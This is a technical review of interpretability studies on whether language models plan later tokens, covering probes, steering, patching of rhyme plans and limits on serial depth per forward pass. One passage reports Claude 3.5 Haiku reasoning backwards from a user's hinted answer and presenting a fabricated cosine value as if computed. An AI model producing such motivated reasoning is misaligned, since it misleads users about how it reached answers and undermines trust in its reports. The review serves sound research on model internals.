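The twelve tasks fall into three groups. The first contains tasks with an explicit procedure: deciding whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times (Parity), deciding whether two points in a graph lie on the same cycle (Cycle), and finding the last digit of a maximum subsequence sum (Subsum). The second contains mathematics problems (GSM8K, MATH and AIME) and logic puzzles (MuSR and Zebra). The third mostly requires knowledge or reading comprehension (CommonsenseQA, MMLU, QuALITY and GPQA). Every task has a fixed set of possible answers, so the answer is always one of 20 tokens.

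The specialist's top-5 accuracy in predicting later tokens was above 50% for the next two and then declined, most clearly on knowledge tasks such as MMLU and GPQA. It stayed higher on Parity and Cycle, where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern. Qwen3-32B, which writes more freely, had much lower accuracy on all tasks. These are raw accuracies, so they can't be compared directly with Ma and Rui's cut-off at the unigram baseline.

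The answer probes give the strongest evidence of a short horizon. In Parity, the model goes through the digits one at a time and keeps a count. The table shows the probability the probe assigns to the correct answer, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | After the third-last digit | After the second-last digit | After the last digit | Highest value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist 7B model | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
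| Qwen3-32B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The prompt contains the whole list of digits, so the answer is settled before the model writes anything. Parity is an unusually harsh test, because a network that had worked out all but one of the remaining digits would still score 0.5. But even with only one digit left to count, the probe did no better than guessing and found no sign that the network had already included it. The answer became readable only when the last reasoning step was done. Similarly, in Cycle, the answer appeared only after the model had written out a complete path or cycle.

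On easier tasks, the probe could predict the answer within the first few tokens of reasoning. This early signal was strongest on knowledge questions such as CommonsenseQA and MMLU. Xu and colleagues call it a "gist" and compare the probe's accuracy with that of Qwen3-32B answering without reasoning. On almost all tasks the probe was less accurate, and full reasoning was more accurate than both. They conclude that the early signal doesn't come from a precise plan. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the model uses its whole network to answer and the probe uses one hidden state. But it does rule out the idea that the model reasons only to write down an answer the probe could have read at the start.

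Hidden states contain enough information about the answer to help decide when reasoning is unnecessary. Xu and colleagues had Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning whenever the early answer probe was very confident. The model skipped reasoning on 16.2% of CommonsenseQA questions, 12.4% of MMLU questions and no Parity problems. Average accuracy over all tasks fell by only 0.03 points.

The third set of probes was trained to predict the length of the reasoning from its first tokens. The predictions were poor on most tasks. They were better on Parity and Subsum, but there the model works through the input item by item, so the probe only needed information about the input's length. The predictions failed on Cycle, where the length of the reasoning depends on the path between the two points, which the model has to find first.

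### Measuring shared information instead

A probe is itself a trained model, so its accuracy depends partly on its size and training data. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tried to avoid this by measuring how much information earlier and later hidden states share. They first compressed each set of hidden states into one code from a fixed list, using an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it). Then they counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and calculated the mutual information:

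$$I(A; B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

If $A$ and $B$ each take two equally likely values, they share one bit when they always match and none when they are independent. In the main test, $A$ summarises all the prompt's hidden states from layers below the last, and $B$ summarises the final hidden state from which the model produces a particular later token. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues scale the results by the largest value in each experiment, so only the shape of the curve matters.

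Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small models, the size of the smallest GPT-3, on artificial tasks. In the first, the model continued strings from an artificial grammar. Shared information was highest for the next token and had dropped to about a fifth of that value ten tokens later. In the second, the prompt listed the connections of a random graph, and the model had to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. The shared information stayed high along the path. On paths of four points, the prompt states shared more information with the second intermediate point than with the first. They suggest that the model works backwards from the goal.

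The longer horizon on path-finding can also be explained without planning. The prompt states include everything that later passes can read from the cache about the prompt. Even if the first pass only stored the list of connections and each later pass worked out its own step, the prompt states would share a lot of information with the later states. High mutual information therefore shows that later choices depend on the prompt, but not that the network worked them out in advance.

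Their test of unchosen branches is more informative. Each graph contained two correct paths and a decoy that shared no points with either. For problems the model solved, they compared how much information the prompt's hidden states shared with the correct path the model did not write and with the decoy. A ratio above 1 means the states shared more information with the unwritten correct path than with the decoy. The table also compares ordinary next-token training with multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several upcoming tokens from each position.

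| Training | Short paths: ratio | Short paths: accuracy | Long paths: ratio | Long paths: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, which would not happen if the prompt states stored the connections equally well for every path. The states must therefore already favour the points on correct paths. But the network may not have found the whole second path, since marking the points next to the start and the goal could be enough to raise the ratio.

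Multi-token training raised the ratio on long paths and lowered it on short ones. The long-path ratio varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.27. On the grammar, the information declined only slightly more slowly with multi-token training. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues find no consistent difference in planning between the two kinds of training, although accuracy on long paths differed by 25 points.

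### Predicting the whole response

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make the much larger claim that models plan some features of the whole response as soon as they have read the prompt. They trained small nonlinear probes on the hidden states of the prompt in eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes predicted how long the response would be, how many steps a mathematical solution would have, which animal would appear in a story, and which option the model would choose after a short explanation. They also predicted whether the model's answer would be correct and whether its verdict on a factual claim would match the truth.

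The probes predicted all six better than chance, and they still worked, though less accurately, on prompts from a different dataset. They worked better on larger models in the same family. They also predicted response length far better than the models did when asked to estimate it before answering.

Chance is a weak baseline for these attributes because many of them depend on the question. A request to explain why oceans matter calls for a longer answer than a request for a date, and a harder mathematics problem needs more steps. A probe can learn these patterns from hidden states that represent only the question. In the Parity result, for example, reasoning length was predictable because input length was. Greedy decoding also makes prediction easier, because each prompt then has exactly one response. Dong and colleagues leave sampled responses to future work.

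They also tracked two of the attributes through the response. Probe accuracy was high at the beginning, dropped in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this pattern as outlining, then local writing, then refinement. But as they describe the test, they reused the probes they had already trained, so the drop could mean that the same information is encoded differently in the middle of a response, where those probes can't detect it.

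### Why broad attributes are readable further ahead

Dong's results don't contradict the finding that exact tokens can be predicted only a short way ahead, because continuations with different wording can share an attribute. Suppose a model could continue a story in 1,000 equally likely ways. A dog appears in 600 of them, but no word is the tenth word in more than 50. Even a perfect predictor could then name the animal only 60% of the time and the tenth word at most 5% of the time. Sampling adds uncertainty that no hidden state could remove, because the later draws haven't happened yet. With both varied wording and sampling, exact-token accuracy would fall with distance even if the model had settled on a dog.

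Stories let researchers directly compare how far ahead different broad attributes can be predicted. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) sampled 500 stories from each of four recent open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters, using the prompt "Write a long story". Another language model, GPT-6 Sol, marked 23,355 important events and labelled whether each changed a character's inner state, a relationship or the outside world. An event could have several labels. Linear probes used the hidden states at the end of each event to predict the labels of later events.

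In every model, the probes predicted the labels of at least the next four events better than a baseline based only on how common each label was. Four events are roughly a third of an average story, which has about twelve. Jung and colleagues then compared the probes with predictors that used only the text so far, converted into vectors by a separate embedding model. Compared with these predictors, the hidden states had a clear advantage only for the next event.

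The horizon is thus at least four events or just one, depending on the baseline. The longer horizon shows that a story's beginning limits what kinds of events are likely later. For example, an unresolved quarrel makes another change in the relationship more likely, regardless of who reads the story. The shorter horizon is closer to what the network adds, but it isn't final, because a better text predictor might match the hidden states on the next event too.

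### Readable, planned and used

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a successful probe does not show that a model is planning. They imagine a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. At "4", a probe for the token five places ahead can learn to predict "14", and one for fifty places ahead can learn to predict "104". If we ignore the separators between numbers, such probes would be right at any distance, so the model would appear to plan ahead without limit. Yet the model only has to add two to the last number, while the probe learns from examples which number appears fifty places later.

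A text-based baseline detects this case, since anyone who sees "4" can make the same prediction. It does not detect two others. A hidden state can contain real information about a later word because the same features help predict the next one, which is the breadcrumbs explanation. Or the network may compute the information and never use it. Ma and Rui found an example of this in their couplets. In the largest models of all three families, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break, but replacing that state changed the rhyme only in Gemma 3 27B.

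If a probe succeeds on new texts, the hidden state contains information about later text in a form the probe can extract. If the probe also beats a strong text predictor, the network has probably made that information easier to extract than it was in the text. A failed probe is weaker evidence, because a larger probe, more training data or another layer might succeed. The failure in Parity is more convincing than most, since the same kind of probe reached 94% or more one step later. Neither result shows that the model uses the information, and Dong and colleagues leave this causal question open for their own findings.

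Jung and colleagues trained a probe that used a direction in the hidden state to predict whether the next event would change a relationship. To test whether this direction has a causal effect, they added it to the hidden state at every step while OLMo 3.1 32B wrote new stories, and subtracted it in other runs. At one of the higher strengths, adding the direction raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. In Gemma 4 31B, whose relationship events were about as easy to predict, both adding and subtracting lowered the share at high strengths, and much of the text broke down. The OLMo result shows only that changing the hidden state along this direction at every step changes the story. The model may not use the direction that way when it writes without intervention.

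## Testing whether planned words shape earlier words

Hanna and Ameisen distinguish two parts of planning. In forward planning, a representation of a word causes the model to write that word two or more tokens later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to choose intermediate words that lead up to that word.

They illustrate the difference with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That would be forward planning, but the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called, so "Austin" probably didn't influence that word.

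Finished text can't establish either kind of planning. In the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", the comparison suits the rabbit, but the line would read the same if the model had written "like a starving" first and then chosen an animal to fit. Experimenters therefore change the model's internal representation of the planned word, leave the preceding text as it is, and check whether the last word and the words before it change.

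### A couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The rabbit line comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. To find out what Haiku represented at each token, they used a transcoder. This is a separate network that learns to reproduce the output of a model's feed-forward parts from their input. In its simplest form, it computes

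$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \tilde{y} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $h$ is the input to a feed-forward part and $\tilde{y}$ approximates its output. Each number in $z$ is the activity of one feature, and training keeps most of them at zero. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active. Lindsey and colleagues' transcoder covered all of Haiku's layers and had 30 million features.

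For a given prompt, they then drew a feature circuit, which they call an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, and its edges show how strongly one feature directly raises another feature or the score of an output token. The graph describes the transcoder's approximation of Haiku, so it only suggests how Haiku works. To test the graph, they raised or lowered the features in Haiku by adding a chosen vector to a hidden state, which is known as steering, and observed what Haiku wrote. The graphs gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

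The prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". With greedy decoding, Haiku added the line about the starving rabbit. The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break, before the second line had begun. At the line break, features for the sound of "it" activated features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then helped produce "rabbit" seven words later. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise, with features for sound and meaning coming together only at the last word.

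The graph for "like", in the middle of the line, contained the same "rabbit" features. These promoted comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the middle of the line changed to suit "habit". Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, give the new line as "His hunger was a powerful habit". This one intervention changed both the rhyme word and the words leading up to it, so the couplet shows forward and backward planning together.

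Lindsey and colleagues also tried the intervention at other tokens, each time suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding a feature for "green" taken from another poem. Only the change at the line break affected the last word. The planning features were active only at the line break, so suppressing them elsewhere could do nothing. Adding "green" elsewhere also had no effect on the last word, which is better evidence that the position matters. The "green" feature is also active on the word "green" in many other kinds of text, so Haiku seems to plan with its ordinary representation of a word.

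They then added "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. The new line ended in the added word 70% of the time, although it usually didn't rhyme. After a first line about clouds and rain, Haiku wrote "And all the world is wet and green". After one about boxes of books, it wrote of stories that make pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit". The earlier words in both lines lead up to the last one, but they hardly do in another line, about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green". The 70% counts only the last word, so it measures forward planning but not how often the rest of the line adapted. One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as much as the word.

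Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the transcoder may have missed such features, or Haiku may not have planned. The 70% figure can't be used to decide between these explanations, because it measures how Haiku responds to an inserted plan, not how often it forms one.

### Working backwards from a hinted answer

Lindsey and colleagues found another case of backward planning in Haiku's written reasoning. Haiku was asked to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it can't calculate that cosine directly. The user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

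In the feature circuit, the 4 from the hint and the 5 from the next step combined in features for dividing 4 by 5, which gives 0.8. The true cosine is about 0.76 (in radians), so without this evidence 0.8 could pass for an honest estimate. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or the division moved Haiku away from 0.8. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the hint, Haiku's reasoning consistently arrived at the new answer. In a similar problem that required the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can calculate, it reached the correct answer whatever the hint was.

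The backward step is easier to verify here than in a poem, because simple arithmetic links the target to the intermediate number. But the task required little forward planning, because the target was already in the prompt and Haiku did not have to come up with a later word. The circuit also doesn't explain why Haiku used the hint, since this method does not trace what caused the attention weights.

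### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether models represent the coming noun when they choose between "a" and "an". They gave five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". All five models chose "a" more than 80% of the time when it was required, but only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" that often when "an" was required. The two smallest models always chose "a", and the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters were in between.

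In the 14-billion-parameter model's circuit, features for "accountant" were already active at "is". They strengthened features that promote "a" or "an", which raised the score of "an". Hanna and Ameisen set the features for the planned noun to zero in cases a model had got right, and multiplied them by five in cases it had got wrong. Zeroing the features made "an" less likely where it was correct, and boosting them made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct. Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help. So the noun seems to matter mainly when the model has to depart from its more common choice, and a correct "a" is little evidence of planning.

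A feature for "accountant" could raise the probability of "an" without planning if its vector happened to resemble the output vector for "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen boosted the noun features while holding all other features fixed, which left only their direct effect on the output. The effect was much weaker, and boosting now hurt as often as it helped. The noun features therefore influence the article largely through intermediate features.

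A second objection is that a model may treat "an accountant" as one long word. Hanna and Ameisen answer it with prompts such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model should write "is 1". The phrase "is 1" is hardly a stock phrase, yet features for the number influenced the choice between "is" and "are". Smaller models could work out the number, but not in time to get the verb right, so they produced errors such as "there are 1 dog".

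The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had part of the mechanism. Boosting their noun features helped them choose "an", but without boosting, far fewer of these features were active when the models failed than when they succeeded. The 14-billion-parameter model had many active in both cases. In all these tests, the planned word was only two tokens ahead, so the model had only one word in between to adapt.

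Maar and colleagues extended the article test to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their method needs no transcoder. To steer an answer from "an eye" to "a heart", they averaged the hidden states at the end of questions about each noun and took the difference:

$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{h}_{\text{heart}} - \bar{h}_{\text{eye}})$$

They added $s$ at a single position near the end of a new question about the eye. In all 23 models, steering towards a noun shifted the articles in the expected direction. The noun itself was harder to change. On questions that strongly suggested one answer, the new noun appeared much less often than in answers to questions that normally lead to it.

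Steering could also change an article directly, without changing any planned noun. Maar and colleagues tested for this by asking Gemma 3 27B questions about numbers. One question said that 4 of 7 keys were lost and asked how many were left. When steered towards 1, the model wrote "is" in 93% of its answers and "1" in 58%. When they added "is" to the prompt instead, it never wrote "1", so steering must have changed more than the verb. But steering worked unusually well on that question. Over all the questions with the answer 3, it changed the number to 1 only 9% of the time. When the correct answer was 1, steering changed the verb in 53% of cases but never the number. Steering therefore often seems to change the verb without replacing the planned answer.

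### Steering rhymes in open models

When writing a couplet, a model can adapt more words to a planned word than when it chooses between "a" and "an". Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen3 models the first lines of 985 couplets and had them write the second lines. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or 80% if a matching vowel was enough.

The feature circuits mostly showed the model starting the second line with little planning. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". About halfway through this second line, features for the approaching end of a line of poetry became active. They led the model to attend back to the end of the first line, which brought features for the sound "-ayed" into the second. The "-ayed" features stayed active until the rhyme.

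To test forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen reversed the sign of the rhyme features at the end of the first line and tripled their strength. They also added the features of a different rhyme at seven times their usual strength. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words in the middle of the second line also changed.

To test whether the changed words in the middle of the line prepared for the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the steered lines and had the model fill it in again while they steered it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both. Without steering, it completed the steered lines with the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases. The changed words had therefore made the new rhyme little more likely. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the Qwen3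 models plan forward but show no strong backward planning in couplets.

The researchers found a possible exception over shorter distances. In a small minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model had a feature for a specific coming word, such as "night" before "in the night". When they steered with such features in simple children's stories, the models sometimes wrote whole phrases that fit the word, including "had a recurring dream". Larger models adapted the phrase more often. But few outputs made sense, contained the word and also had earlier words adapted to it, and the results depended heavily on how strongly the researchers steered.

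Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion. They chose ten groups of rhyming words and computed steering vectors from 85 first lines per group, using either the last word of the line or the line break. For each pair of groups, they used the layer and position with the strongest effect. In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. For example, Gemma 2 9B continued a first line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

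Their test of backward planning removes the first line and the last word of the second. Suppose a model has written "And stood for years, enduring every trick" after a line ending in "brick". It then sees only "And stood for years, enduring every" and has to complete it. If the earlier words lead towards "trick", the model should choose a word with that rhyme more often than it does when completing lines written for other rhymes. All 23 models passed this test. Steered lines led to their new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

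The comparison with steered lines matters because a line's topic alone can lead to a rhyming word. Someone continuing a poem about a bird's wing may well mention singing without thinking of rhyme. Steering leaves the bird in the first line but replaces the rhyme, so the topic of that line can't explain why the second line now leads to "light". Topic could still explain part of the effect, though, because the steering vector may also carry some of the typical topics of lines that end in "-ight".

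Every model Maar and colleagues tested writes lines that lean towards the coming rhyme to some extent, but the effect is weaker in small models, and steering worked much less well in the untuned versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B. This evidence supports a more modest claim than their conclusion that implicit planning is universal and starts at 1 billion parameters, the size of the smallest model they tested. The tests also concern a whole group of rhyming words, while Lindsey and colleagues found features for individual words. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between "light" and "night", which rhyme, they could change the probability of a word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B.

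Maar and colleagues also traced how Gemma 2 9B uses the rhyme. Two attention heads attend to the end of the first line from every token of the second, so the rhyme is available from the start of the second line. But these heads affect the prediction only at certain tokens, usually late in the line. The researchers ran the model without steering and replaced only the outputs of these heads with those from a steered run. In four couplets, this reproduced between 59% and 93% of the steering's effect on the choice between two continuations. In the Qwen3 circuits, unlike in Gemma 2 9B, the rhyme features become active only about halfway through the second line or later.

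### The line break in Gemma 3 27B

Activation patching replaces part of a model's internal state with the corresponding part from another run. Ma and Rui used it to test where in the text a model stores the rhyme. They compared the last word of the first line with the line break that follows, in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families.

They first trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyme word. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted it clearly better than one at the first word of the new line. In Gemma 3, the largest gap at any layer grew from 11 points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In the smaller Qwen3 and Llama models, the gap was indistinguishable from zero. Large models thus concentrate information about the rhyme at the line break, whereas in general text, probes fail to predict a word eight tokens ahead.

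The patching experiment used pairs of prompts that differ in one word. In one pair, the first line ends in "fright" in one prompt and "fear" in the other, and the second line begins "and hoped that" in both. The researchers ran the model on the "fright" version but replaced the hidden state at one position with the state from the "fear" version, then counted how often the finished line rhymed with "fear". The table shows the percentage of lines that rhymed with the replacement word when they replaced the states in all layers at once, over five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each.

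| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75 | 2 |

Patching the line break had a substantial effect only in Gemma 3 27B. The effect of patching a single layer peaked at layer 33, where 63% of lines took the new rhyme (95% interval 48 to 78%). In the other 13 models, no more than 7% of lines did. Patching the last word in Gemma 3 27B worked well in early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to work. Ma and Rui call this a handoff, because from about that layer on, the rhyme depends mainly on the state at the line break. Steering vectors produced the same pattern in the largest model of each family, with success rates of 85 to 95% at Gemma's line break.

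Ma and Rui traced the handoff to five attention heads, three in layer 28 and two in layer 30. At the line break, three of the five give at least 95% of their attention to the last word of the first line. To isolate the heads' effect, Ma and Rui first ran the "fright" prompt, replacing only the state at that last word, and saved each head's output at the line break. They then ran the original prompt again and inserted only the saved outputs of the five heads. The new rhyme appeared 57% of the time, or 90% as often as when they replaced the whole state at the best layer. Inserting the outputs of only one, two or three heads had almost no effect, and inserting those of randomly chosen heads had none. The estimate is rough because it is based on five pairs of prompts.

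These heads bring the rhyme to the line break, whereas the two heads in Gemma 2 9B carry it from the end of the first line into the second. Ma and Rui also patched the outputs of the feed-forward parts at the line break, but this had no effect on the rhyme. This suggests that Gemma 3 27B mostly copies the sound of the first line to the line break. Unlike Haiku, which chose "rabbit" at that point, it may not choose a specific word such as "night" there.

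### Why the conclusions differ

The studies' measurements agree more than their conclusions do. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B, a model that Ma and Rui didn't test. The remaining differences come mostly from where each study intervened and how it tested the words before the rhyme.

| Study | Models | Position of the change | Test of the words before the rhyme |
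|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | Does the line change to suit a different last word? |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | End of the first line | Does the steered line make the new rhyme easier, with the first line still in view? |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion | Last word or line break | Does the line still lead to the rhyme without the first line? |
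| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 billion | Last word and line break, separately | None |

Changing the state at the last word of the first line is weak evidence of a stored plan. A model could write most of the second line without taking rhyme into account, then use the state at "fright" to choose a final word that rhymes with it. If experimenters replaced that state with the state at "fear", the model would rhyme with "fear" instead, because the replacement changes which word it has to rhyme with, much as editing the first line would. This kind of steering should therefore work on any model that can rhyme, so Maar and colleagues' case for planning depends on their test of the intermediate words.

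Changing the model's state at the line break is a stronger test, because later tokens can still attend to the cached keys and values of "fright". If the model rhymes with "fear" anyway, the rhyme must come from the state at the line break. Maar and colleagues found supporting evidence in Gemma 2 9B, where one feature is active on words that rhyme with "night" and on the line break after a first line with that ending. It is not active on the line break after the second line, when no rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not active on line breaks, and steering that model there has little effect.

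A model may still be planning even if patching the line break has no effect. It might form the plan partway through the second line, as the Qwen3 circuits suggest, or keep a second copy of the rhyme elsewhere. Maar and colleagues found two usable copies in Gemma 3 27B. The model still rhymed well when they blocked attention to only the first line's last word or only the line break, but not when they blocked both. Its lines led most strongly to the rhyme when it could attend to both.

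Ma and Rui's experiment also can't detect backward planning, because their prompts fixed the first three words of the second line and they scored only the rhyme at the end. They found that most models depend on the first line's last word throughout the second line. These models could still be choosing earlier words to lead to the rhyme, since a model can use "fright" at every step when choosing the next word.

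Hanna and Ameisen's results conflict more directly with those of Maar and colleagues, because both teams tested the intermediate words in Qwen3 models. But Maar and colleagues used a more sensitive test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a steered line raises the chance of an "-ain" ending from 3% to 8% when the model sees that line alone. Maar and colleagues would count this as backward planning, since it is well above chance. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the steering is still on and produces the new rhyme 40% of the time by itself, so the words in the line might add only a percentage point or two. This could explain why all 23 models passed Maar and colleagues' test while Qwen3 showed almost no effect in Hanna and Ameisen's. The most likely explanation is that backward planning in couplets is common but slight in open models of this size. The single Haiku couplet is a much stronger case,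 though Lindsey and colleagues chose it because their method worked on it.

### Words that a model is ready to write

A newer method looks for representations of possible later words without training a transcoder or a probe for each task. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, calls it the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$, the lens measures how a small change in the hidden state at position $t$ affects the final hidden states at that position and all later ones:

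$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average covers positions in a thousand ordinary texts. Together, $J_\ell$ and the model's output matrix give one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the hidden state in a token's direction makes the model, on average, more likely to write that token now or later.

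With the lens, experimenters can also measure how far a hidden state extends along the directions of two words, then swap the two values and leave the rest of the state unchanged. Swapping the values for "rabbit" and "habit" at a line break would test for a planned word more narrowly than replacing the whole state, which also changes whatever else the model stores there.

The lens can detect words that the model never writes. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, "halfway" and "done" ranked high in the lens as the model counted, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. Such words can still influence the text. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in conversations without interruptions, and removing the representations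 of words such as "honest" largely undid the improvement. Words that the model was ready to write therefore influenced its behaviour, but this is not forward planning, which requires the represented word to appear in the text.

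## How much lookahead fits in one forward pass

To write a rhyming couplet, a model mostly has to carry a sound from one line to the next. Other texts need more work before the next token. To name the first turn on the way out of a maze, for example, a model has to find the whole route. If it writes only the first turn, it has to find the route within a single forward pass, and the number of layers limits how many steps it can take that each depend on the last.

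### Serial depth and width

Serial depth is the number of computing steps that must happen one after another. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but four people can do them in three rounds: four pairs at once, then two pairs of sums, then the last pair. More people would add width, the amount of work that can happen at the same time, but they couldn't reduce this to two rounds because each addition combines only two numbers.

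Each layer of a transformer is like one round. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) call the number of layers the depth and define width as the product of the number of attention heads, the length of the vectors, and the bits per number.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts the operations on the longest path from the tokens a model reads to its next-token probabilities, where each operation combines at most two numbers. In a transformer, a path can move from an earlier position to a later one only through attention, and each move takes it up a layer. Recurrent networks pass a state from token to token within the same layer, so their longest path grows with the length of the text.

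For Gemma 3 27B and a text of $T$ tokens, the count is at most

$$11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$$

This gives a chain of 11,522 operations for 1,024 tokens and 11,662 for 131,072. The layers that attend to the whole text read 128 times as many keys and values for the longer text, but adding up the extra terms lengthens the chain by only about 1%. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication, so these counts don't mean that Gemma can reason thousands of steps ahead.

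More parameters don't necessarily add depth either. A mixture-of-experts model has many feed-forward parts side by side in each layer but runs only a few of them for each token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth bound of 4,096 for such a design with 91 billion parameters and 28 layers, compared with 11,268 for the much smaller Gemma 3 12B. They suggest that mixture-of-experts models generally have lower depth. But *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives a bound of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, a newer mixture-of-experts model. Their generalisation therefore looks doubtful.

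Layer count is a better guide to how many sequential steps of computation fit in one forward pass. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that this depth closely follows layer count in open models and has grown slowly in recent years. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, most of the progress since GPT-4 has come from something other than longer chains of computation within a forward pass.

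Complexity theory suggests that limited depth restricts planning in particular. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits can't solve certain planning problems that an ordinary step-by-step program solves efficiently. But these results are about problems that grow without limit, so they can't be used to calculate how many steps a model with 60 layers can plan.

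### Doubling the distance at each layer

Some tasks that seem to need many sequential steps can be done in far fewer. Suppose a prompt lists eight one-way connections, from A to B, B to C and so on up to H to I, and asks where the path from A ends. Following the connections one at a time takes eight steps.

Now suppose the network has one position for each letter, and each position stores the letter that its own letter leads to. In each layer, every position looks up the position of its stored letter and replaces that letter with the one stored there. Attention can do this lookup. If A's position stores C, its query matches the key at C's position, and it copies the value from there.

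| Position | Stored at first | After one layer | After two layers | After three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | E | I |
| C | D | E | G | – |
| E | F | G | I | – |
| G | H | I | – | – |

A dash means that the route has ended. The distance covered doubles with each layer, from one connection to two, four and eight, so 20 layers could in principle cover about a million. This requires width, because the segments A will need can't be identified in advance and every position therefore has to extend its own segment in every layer.

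### A network that looks nine steps ahead

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that a transformer can use this method on graphs with branches, loops and dead ends. Their network reads a list of connections, a start and a target, then writes a depth-first search one node at a time, moving to a neighbour it hasn't visited or going back when there is none. Lookahead improves its choice of neighbour, because it prefers one from which it can reach the target within a certain number of steps.

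The first layer joins the two ends of each connection into one record. The second finds the nodes one step away from each end. Each of the following layers doubles that distance, and the last layer checks whether the target is among the nodes found. With $k$ layers, where $k$ is at least 3, the horizon is

$$L = 1 + 2^{k-3}$$

In a six-layer network, three layers double the distance covered, from one step to eight, and the step to the neighbour brings the total to nine. A twelve-layer network would have a horizon of 513 steps. The check only establishes whether the target is within reach, so the network doesn't necessarily take the shortest route.

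Adding layers can also reduce the width a model needs. Ma and Sojoudi prove that with a single layer, even depth-first search without lookahead requires a width that grows with the square of the number of nodes if the graph has many connections. With two layers, the required width is only about $N \log N$ for $N$ nodes. For a graph of 1,000 nodes, ignoring constant factors, the width falls from a million to about ten thousand.

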